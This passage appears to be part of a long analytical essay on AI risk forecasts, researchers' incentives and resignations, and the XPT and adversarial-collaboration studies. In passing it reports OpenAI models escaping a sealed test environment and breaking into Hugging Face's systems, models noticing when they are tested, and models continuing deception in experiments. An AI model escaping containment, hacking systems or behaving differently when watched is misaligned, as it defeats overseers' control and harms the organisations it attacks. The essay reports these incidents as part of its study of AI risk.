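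Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, in which case 80% of the panel will vote for that scenario. She also thinks that if progress is slower, 15% will vote for it anyway, because panelists will judge the same events differently. She should then expect 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, of the panel to vote for rapid progress. That is close to the reported 23% but more than twice her probability of rapid progress. Her answer would equal her probability only if she expected the whole panel to agree. Readers can't work out her probability from her answer without knowing how divided she expects the vote to be.

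Critics pointed this out soon after publication, and the Forecasting Research Institute reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The average answer for the slow scenario was 28%, which combines people who expected AI to stall with people who expected it to keep improving for five years. In this scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and empty the dishwasher. Someone who expected much less than this still had to choose it as the nearest match. The original report therefore misread the 28% when it took it as the chance that AI would stay close to its current level.

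## Whether researchers would say the same if the danger were real

In using the word "meaningless", Branwen assumes that researchers would tell the public the same things whatever the facts were. One way to check this is to ask what reasons researchers have, apart from the truth, to sound calm or alarmed. The other is to look at researchers who changed what they said, when they did so, and what evidence they gave.

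### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

Academics have long preferred to sound cautious, because hype has embarrassed their field before. Company employees can face more direct pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later helped write *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish.

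Researchers can still be under pressure not to criticize a company after they leave it. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It says that companies may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if the staff promise not to disparage their employer.

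Other pressures encourage researchers to sound alarmed. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating what their products can do, to raise the companies' value and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Anyone who says a system might end the world is also saying it is extraordinarily powerful. Alarm can also bring fame, and it brings funding to people who work on AI safety.

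People can easily use these motives to explain opposite statements. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. ClawdBytes (2026) found the timing suspicious, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of $1 trillion each. By September, critics were also attributing the companies' warnings about extinction to a wish for high valuations. If a share offering can explain both reassurance and alarm, it doesn't help a listener decide which to discount.

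Altman's own statements changed several times in little more than a year.

| Date | What Altman said |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI puts entry-level jobs at serious risk |
| May 2026 | He had been "pretty wrong" about the economic impact |
| July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity", and it will be "hugely positive" |
| September 2026 | AI is entering a frightening phase that people may be unable to control |

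The statement of May 2026 suited OpenAI, but it also fit the evidence, since AI had had little effect on total employment. As a small piece of evidence, Altman said he had tried letting AI answer his messages and emails and had gone back to answering them by hand. The July remark is harder to defend. Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that only days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

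The four statements are about different things, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But they show that a company leader's public comments can change a great deal, which Branwen's description doesn't allow for. If the comments change with the audience or the week's news, though, we learn no more about the danger from them than we would from comments that never changed.

### What a costly warning shows

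Courts and historians give more weight to testimony that harms the person who gives it. The likelihood ratio explains why they do and what limits that extra weight should have.

Suppose that 40% of researchers would believe AI was dangerous if it really was, and that 20% would believe it even if it wasn't. Suppose also that warnings are fashionable, so every believer gives one, and so do half of the others, for money or attention. If the danger is real, 70% of researchers give a warning: the 40% who believe in it plus half of the remaining 60%. If it isn't real, 60% still do. The likelihood ratio is 70/60, or about 1.2, so a listener who thought the danger was 20% likely before hearing a researcher's warning should raise that to only about 23%.

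Now suppose that giving a warning means losing a job and a large amount of money. Nobody who disbelieves the warning would give it, and perhaps only one believer in ten would. A researcher then gives a warning 4% of the time if the danger is real and 2% of the time if it isn't. The ratio is 2, so the listener's probability that the danger is real should rise from 20% to 33%.

In this example the ratio cannot exceed 2, however much the researcher gives up. The sacrifice screens out people who don't believe what they are saying, but it doesn't make the believers any more likely to be right. The weight a sincere warning deserves still depends on how reliably researchers' beliefs match the truth.

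By the same reasoning, if a researcher whose job is to prevent AI disasters says the danger is small, that is stronger evidence than the same claim from a chief executive with a product to sell.

Legal liability also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say. After the warnings of September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) suggested judging sincerity by whether Anthropic would mention the risk of extinction in its share prospectus. The State of AI explains that a company files this document with the American securities regulator, and that its officers and directors sign it. They have much more to lose from a misleading prospectus than from a careless interview. But investors can sue over a risk that the company left out, so its lawyers have a reason to list every risk they can think of. Leaving extinction out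 would therefore be more informative than including it.

### Hinton, Bengio and the effect of ChatGPT

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Until shortly before then, he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He said he changed his mind mainly because recent language models had impressed him and because he had come to think that digital networks have an advantage over brains, since many copies of one network can share what each learns.

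Hinton had noticed the trend by 2020, when he joked, in a line Branwen quotes, that extrapolating GPT-3's performance suggests the answer to life, the universe and everything is "just 4.398 trillion parameters". He took almost three more years to warn the public. When he did, he gave up a senior job and criticised the technology that had made him famous, so it is hard to explain the warning as self-interest.

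Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In March 2023 he joined more than 1,000 experts who called for a six-month halt to advanced AI research, and in May, according to Fortune (2023), he described the competition between technology companies as "unhealthy". Bengio (2026) gives his fullest account of what changed in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published in October. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He now calls this "motivated reasoning", and says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

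He says ChatGPT changed his mind by showing him that very capable systems that nobody knew how to control were much closer than he had assumed.

The letter is some of the best support for Branwen's argument, because Bengio, a leader of the field, admits in it that his earlier calm didn't depend on the facts. But Branwen thought researchers were mainly placating the public, whereas Bengio says he was deceiving himself, which listeners could not have detected by asking whether he was honest. His account also calls for some caution, because he wrote it more than three years after he changed his mind, and converts may remember their earlier selves as blinder than they were.

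Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI, and says that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in the month he wrote. He urges employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies, and tells them that groups like his lack time and "people like you". This advice could help LawZero recruit, so it deserves somewhat less weight. His admission about his own past deserves more trust because it damages his reputation for judgement, although it also makes his appeal more persuasive.

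Both men changed their public position after ChatGPT, when the average researcher's forecast also moved, rather than after GPT-3. Contrary to Branwen's literal claim, they did change what they said in response to evidence, but two or three years after the evidence that had convinced him.

More admissions followed as AI improved. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, because AI was speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. An admission of error is much more informative when the original forecast is also on record, as Todd's was. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews takes back an article he wrote for Vox eleven years earlier, in which he worried that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a charitable movement.

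### Three statements from autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), he had moved to Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach. In his resignation post he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

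Coxon knew about the risk when he entered the industry. He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, that the world had looked very different three years earlier, and that it takes time to absorb emotionally that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong. Huxiu reports that the work at first felt to him much like any other mathematical research. By the time he left, he was frightened by the abilities he expected the next models to have.

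As evidence, he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that models now detect when people are testing them and reason about it, and that recent hacking incidents at several companies had made the danger plain. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that his concern was what the pressure to race would do later. Saying he had seen no such compromise makes him more credible, since someone who only wanted to damage the company would be unlikely to volunteer it.

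He lost his Anthropic shares by resigning, because employees have to stay six months before they own any and he left two months short of that. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. But he still had some financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares, and the post brought him an enormous audience. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he can estimate the chance of extinction.

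Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, Branwen has good reason to distrust public reassurance, but is wrong to think that it conceals no real beliefs about the danger. Anonymous surveys would then be a better way than public comments to find out what researchers believe.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web stressed that Hubinger was a current employee, not someone who had left with a grievance.

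The statement about the missing plan is hard to dismiss because it is awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to have a senior employee say such a thing. The probability should surprise listeners less. Hubinger had been writing about how AI systems might deceive their developers since at least 2019, and people often choose a career in AI safety because they already think the danger is serious. He did not present the figure as a change of mind or name new evidence for it. His work also becomes more important the more dangerous people think AI is.

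David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October after three and a half years there. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken" and said AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes his main proposal, to run AI laboratories as carefully as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

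Robinson gave an argument that outsiders can examine. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him describing OpenAI's method as trial and error, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, and he gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. Anyone can count later incidents and judge whether they are getting more serious, but no similar count could confirm or refute Hubinger's 10%.

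Departures like these aren't always about the technology. The eight people New York Magazine interviewed had left in different years and for different reasons, including cooperation with the military and a wish to study unemployment from outside the companies. Huxiu concludes that they had known about the risks all along but had lost trust in the companies' leaders. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. When someone resigns because they no longer trust their managers, the resignation is stronger evidence about how the company behaves than about what its systems will be able to do, though both affect the chance of a catastrophe.

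### Sceptics who kept their view

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but did not join them in their alarm about AI. He knows neural networks as well as they do, so experts in the subject can evidently reach a different conclusion.

Scaling rests partly on an idea that LeCun promoted. He compared machine learning to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Branwen reproduced one of LeCun's 2019 slides and thought GPT-3 showed that the cake was "finally rising". But LeCun thinks that systems trained mainly on text will not understand the physical world or plan well, and that human-level AI needs a different design.

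In January 2022, LeCun said there were some things no text model would learn, however large, such as that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later chatbots answered such questions easily, but LeCun kept the general claim. He has also kept his view that fears of AI wiping out humanity are unfounded.

Yann LeCun's timeline for human-level AI is closer to the company leaders' than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that it would take several years, if not a decade, and said this was compatible with Altman's forecast. He also has a financial interest, because he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company based on his alternative to language models.

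Gary Marcus, a psychologist, has argued for years that larger networks alone will not reason reliably, and that developers should combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. In a footnote, Branwen accuses people like Marcus of preparing excuses for when AI passes a test of common sense they once respected. Branwen doesn't quote Marcus. A better target is Marcus's March 2022 essay, which argued that deep learning was hitting a wall. ChatGPT came out that November, and AI had proved major theorems by the end of 2026.

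Marcus can reply that text prediction alone did not produce those proofs, and that programs that follow explicit rules checked the results. His more precise forecasts have done better, including the one about difficult tasks, which came true in 2025. Marcus doubts scaling but still thinks that AI needs restraint, and he signed the March 2023 call for a pause. A listener therefore can't infer his view of the danger from his view of scaling.

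In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". In a companion essay, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement. The story is a fair reminder that insiders have been sincere, alarmed and wrong. But Newport's flat denial gives no date, so events could refute it but never confirm it.

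Kokotajlo's record is unusual because he has revised his forecasts in both directions. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had pushed back his dates because progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. By July he and a co-author had raised their estimate of its speed. A forecaster who becomes less alarmed and then more alarmed within a year, citing measurements each time, is more likely to be following the evidence than one whose alarm only grows, who may be caught up in a mood.

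### How far the cases represent the profession

The public hears about resignations because they are striking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that departures like Coxon's are not uncommon, but that this time people who still worked at the company publicly agreed, which was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's resignation drew so much more attention than earlier ones, including Hinton's. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, but the size of that audience doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. As Gizmodo observed, he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets.

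Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 researchers and one in 500 resigns in alarm each year. Newspapers would have 20 resignations to report, or one every two or three weeks, and readers could conclude that alarm was widespread in the profession. The other 9,980 researchers would not appear in the news. A rise in resignations would be more informative than any single one, but only after allowing for growth in the number of researchers.

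Staying in the industry doesn't mean a researcher is calm about the danger, either. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's direction was seriously risky. He says that they stayed because they expected the race to go on whatever they did, and that they tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Others may keep quiet to protect their shares or their jobs.

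The warnings of September 2026 were also far from independent. Altman, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger all spoke within days of one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the day before Coxon's announcement, Pachocki called the world unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. The four had seen many of the same incidents, and Hubinger was replying directly to Coxon, so their warnings are not four separate pieces of evidence.

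Hinton and Bengio are enough to prove Branwen wrong if he means that no researcher's public statements respond to evidence. But if he means only that most researchers' statements don't, he could accept both as exceptions, and only a representative sample could show whether he was right.

Samuel Marks, who works on the supervision of AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, a claim that such a sample could test. Senior staff often learn about unreleased models first, so the pattern might mean that people become more worried as they see more. But Anthropic's founders started it partly because they feared what AI might do, and many of its senior people joined early for the same reason, so they may have been more worried from the start. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask the same employees how concerned they are before and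 after they gain access to new models.

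## Whether any forecast of AI catastrophe deserves weight

Branwen's argument is a reason to discount researchers who say that AI is safe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) discount the worried researchers' numbers too. They think governments should ignore every probability anyone has given for an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In their view, Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.01% are both guesses, even if sincere.

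They object only to using these numbers in public policy, not to academics making such forecasts or companies relying on them privately. They think a government that limits people's freedom has to give reasons the public can examine, and a forecaster's say-so isn't one. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they argue, everyone would ask for evidence. People tend to trust numbers more than words because numbers usually come from some method, but a number can also be a guess.

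A forecaster could defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a theory, or by showing a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three defences fail for AI catastrophe.

### No similar events and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, but the estimate would still be accurate enough to sell insurance. Political events are harder to forecast. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties.

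People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They acknowledge that no reference class is perfect, so AI catastrophe differs from political events only in degree. But the choice of reference class matters much more for AI catastrophe. An estimate will be high if it starts from how often humans have wiped out less intelligent species, and low if it starts from how slowly the world usually changes.

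A good theory can support a forecast when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together, the estimates of frequency and size give a probability of catastrophe that other scientists can check.

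Nothing comparable exists for AI. The best-known attempts, such as Cotra's comparison with the human brain, rest on much shakier assumptions than asteroid forecasts do. They also estimate only when powerful AI might arrive, so even a perfect version of Cotra's model would not give the chance that people lose control of it.

### Why a track record can't settle it

Past accuracy might be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, an excellent record of predicting elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens were about to land.

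Catastrophe forecasts can't supply the missing track record. Suppose a calm forecaster says AI has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a worried one says 10%. If humanity survives, the calm forecaster gave that outcome 99.9% and the worried one gave it 90%, a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. A listener who began by trusting them equally should end the century only 53% confident that the calm forecaster was right. If the danger were spread evenly over 75 years, ten safe years would raise the listener's confidence from 50% to just 50.3%. To become 95% confident, the listener would need to see humanity survive about 29 separate dangers to which the two forecasters had assigned these same probabilities.

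Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that large numbers of other forecasts would not help either. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million danger a probability of 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and those differences hardly affect their average scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more severely, F would need about a hundred million.

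The trillion depends on F and G forecasting different events, which is an odd feature of the example. Most of the difference between their scores therefore comes from luck in which events happen. If they forecast the same events, most of that luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. That is still far more than any forecaster will make, but a tester could also ask only about rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent dangers, at least one should happen 95% of the time, so if none does, the forecasts were probably too high.

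Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to say that no one can detect when forecasters exaggerate rare risks. Their argument about reference classes is better, because the harder problem is finding hundreds of dangers similar enough to AI catastrophe for the results to be relevant.

### Which way the guesses lean

They also think the published estimates are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and from there it is easy to believe the change might be for the worse. Many forecasters also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. Some scoring rules can also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure between several small numbers has a reason to report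 the largest.

The XPT tournament somewhat supports the worry about selection. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, according to figures that readers discuss in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

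Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out most reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that people who want to restrict AI have to prove their case, so only exaggeration matters. This is a reasonable view about who should bear the burden of proof in politics, but it doesn't make the danger smaller. Bengio has admitted that he played down the risk so he could keep doing work he loved, which shows that researchers can also have motives for guessing low.

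### Acting without a number

Defenders of these forecasts reply that policymakers act on probabilities whether or not they state them. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, because at 0.1% the expected saving is 0.1% × 1/10 × $100 trillion, or $10 billion. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the programme is acting as if the chance were below 0.1%.

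The same example shows how a wide range of estimates can still be useful. If some advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and others at 20%, all of them should support the programme at $10 billion. At $1 trillion, it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%, so the advisers will disagree and the government needs to know who is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that a policy would raise it either. Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have a rough number in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they wrote that this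 was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a figure of around 0.015%.

Their warning about calculations like the one above is still sound. Someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad can use a tiny probability of it to justify almost any policy, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. The calculation also assumes that the programme will cut the risk by a tenth, and nobody has a record of estimating such reductions correctly. Writing the numbers down lets critics see which assumption matters, but that assumption may still be a guess.

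Defenders can also point out that forecasters have done well on events with few close precedents. In mid-December 2021, while some commentators were writing that Russia would not invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that it would by the end of 2022. They had raised this to 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But countries have invaded one another many times, and the forecasters could see troops gathering. Their success is a reason to assign probabilities to unusual political events, but only weak evidence that anyone can forecast extinction reliably.

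### What the XPT participants estimated

The XPT participants spent months estimating the risk of catastrophe, including from AI. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (median) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction (middle half of answers) | About 0% to 1% | 0.25% to 12% |
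| AI causes a catastrophe (median) | 2.13% | 12% |

An expert around the 75th percentile gave an estimate at least 100 times as high as a superforecaster around the 25th. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of models. Some imagined AI persuading people to give it control of critical systems, while others expected it to look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

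People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This suggests that a person's general outlook influences their estimates, since knowing how neural networks work is little help in predicting nuclear war. The pattern could also reflect a shared and possibly correct belief about something that affects all these risks, such as how well governments handle emergencies.

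Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's answers. People who did this well gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. These participants also made extreme long-range forecasts, though their short-range ones were not extreme. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result. However, the less worried participants were equally safe from embarrassment, and predicting other people's opinions is not the same as predicting what AI will do.

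Four months of discussion changed few minds on either side. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new kinds of forecasting tournament, says debates like this tend to stall because nobody can reliably weigh the conflicting claims.

### Accuracy on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute used the 38 questions with known answers to test whether participants' short-term accuracy was related to their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one estimate of extinction risk over another.

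This could mean that skill at short-term forecasting has nothing to do with views on extinction, but 38 questions are too few to establish that. With so few, scores depend heavily on luck, which hides any connection between skill and those views. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill, and the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.3. The correlation between scores and low risk estimates would then be only about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). Even with all 169 participants, a standard test would miss a correlation that small about half the time.

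The result is even harder to interpret because many of the questions were about climate technology, weapons and other subjects. Someone could be good at forecasting AI and bad at forecasting hydrogen prices, or the reverse.

Even a strong correlation would leave room for doubt. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that close within two years, and in one large project the average question stayed open for only 214 days. People who are good at those questions may share a habit, such as expecting little to change, that makes their forecasts accurate over seven months but inaccurate over 75 years. The institute's result is therefore a reason not to use the short-term scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%, but it doesn't show that the two estimates are equally good.

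### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether the superforecasters were unworried only because they had never heard the best arguments for worrying. The study, run in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had each put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, most of them recruited through the effective altruism community or Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

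The two groups argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in three online sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

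| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

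In the study's follow-up surveys, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which is evidence against the idea that they disagreed simply because they hadn't listened to each other. Rosenberg and colleagues call this only moderate evidence, which seems right given that the study had 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed.

Differences about the near future also explained little. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning events, mostly before 2030, that would change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good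 crux with a sceptic whose estimate of the risk starts at 1%, then rises to 3.4% if the event happens or falls to 0.4% if it doesn't, which is a large change for the sceptic but leaves most of the gap in place.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in 2026 demonstrated part of what the METR question describes. But escaping a test doesn't show that a system could survive and gather resources while people try to shut it down.

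Different expectations about the long run remained a possible explanation for the groups' disagreement. The groups nearly agreed when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the sceptics thought the danger would take much longer to arrive. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Some sceptics didn't consider their own numbers reassuring, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

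The other surviving explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals extinct. These two reference classes conflict, which makes an estimate from past events unreliable. For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since respected colleagues usually change their minds for a reason, but it means that estimates within each group are far from independent.

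### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that part of the disagreement may come from asking people for a single probability. He imagines a die with only three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and up to four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance, which here comes from the three hidden sides.

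He applies this to the two groups' starting probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Suppose each group divides its total confidence among catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance, then calculates its probability of catastrophe by leaving out ignorance and taking catastrophe's share of the rest.

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
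| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

On these figures, the groups agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. A small amount of new evidence could also change the concerned group's probability a lot. If its evidence against catastrophe rose from 0.0015 to 0.0045, its probability would fall from 25% to 10%, though the group would still be ignorant of almost everything relevant. Lohn chose the numbers to show what is mathematically possible. He thinks the groups probably did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe, since only one of them found the extinction of less intelligent species persuasive.

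Lohn recommends continuing to ask experts for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is on each side. This would give governments some of the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor demand. Lohn admits that it wouldn't make the numbers accurate. Combining several experts' answers also creates new problems. In one of his examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on whether the rest of their confidence reflects ignorance or evidence against catastrophe, and on which rule the analyst uses to combine their answers.

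### From capability to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI capabilities because these build up a track record, but they warn that a milestone can be less significant than its name suggests. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought it was little evidence about whether AI would replace workers, and even less about whether it would kill people.

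The two groups in the adversarial collaboration were far apart on risk even though they agreed about capability. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. An earlier survey, conducted after the XPT, had a similar result. When the organisers told participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold gap remained when both groups assumed the same technology. Part of the increase may come from the wording, since the new question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause.

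A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two forecasters both give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving this century. The first thinks there is a 5% chance that such systems would act in ways that could kill everyone, and a 5% chance that people and their safeguards would then fail to stop them. The second puts both chances at 50%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.2% for the first forecaster and 22.5% for the second. If both learned that powerful AI was certain to arrive this century, their estimates would rise only to 0.25% and 25%.

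Experiments can provide some evidence about how AI systems will behave. Lohn cites a study in which models that had begun to deceive people continued 85% of the time, and another in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. But more capable models may behave differently from today's, and a simulation can't show whether a real leader would take the advice.

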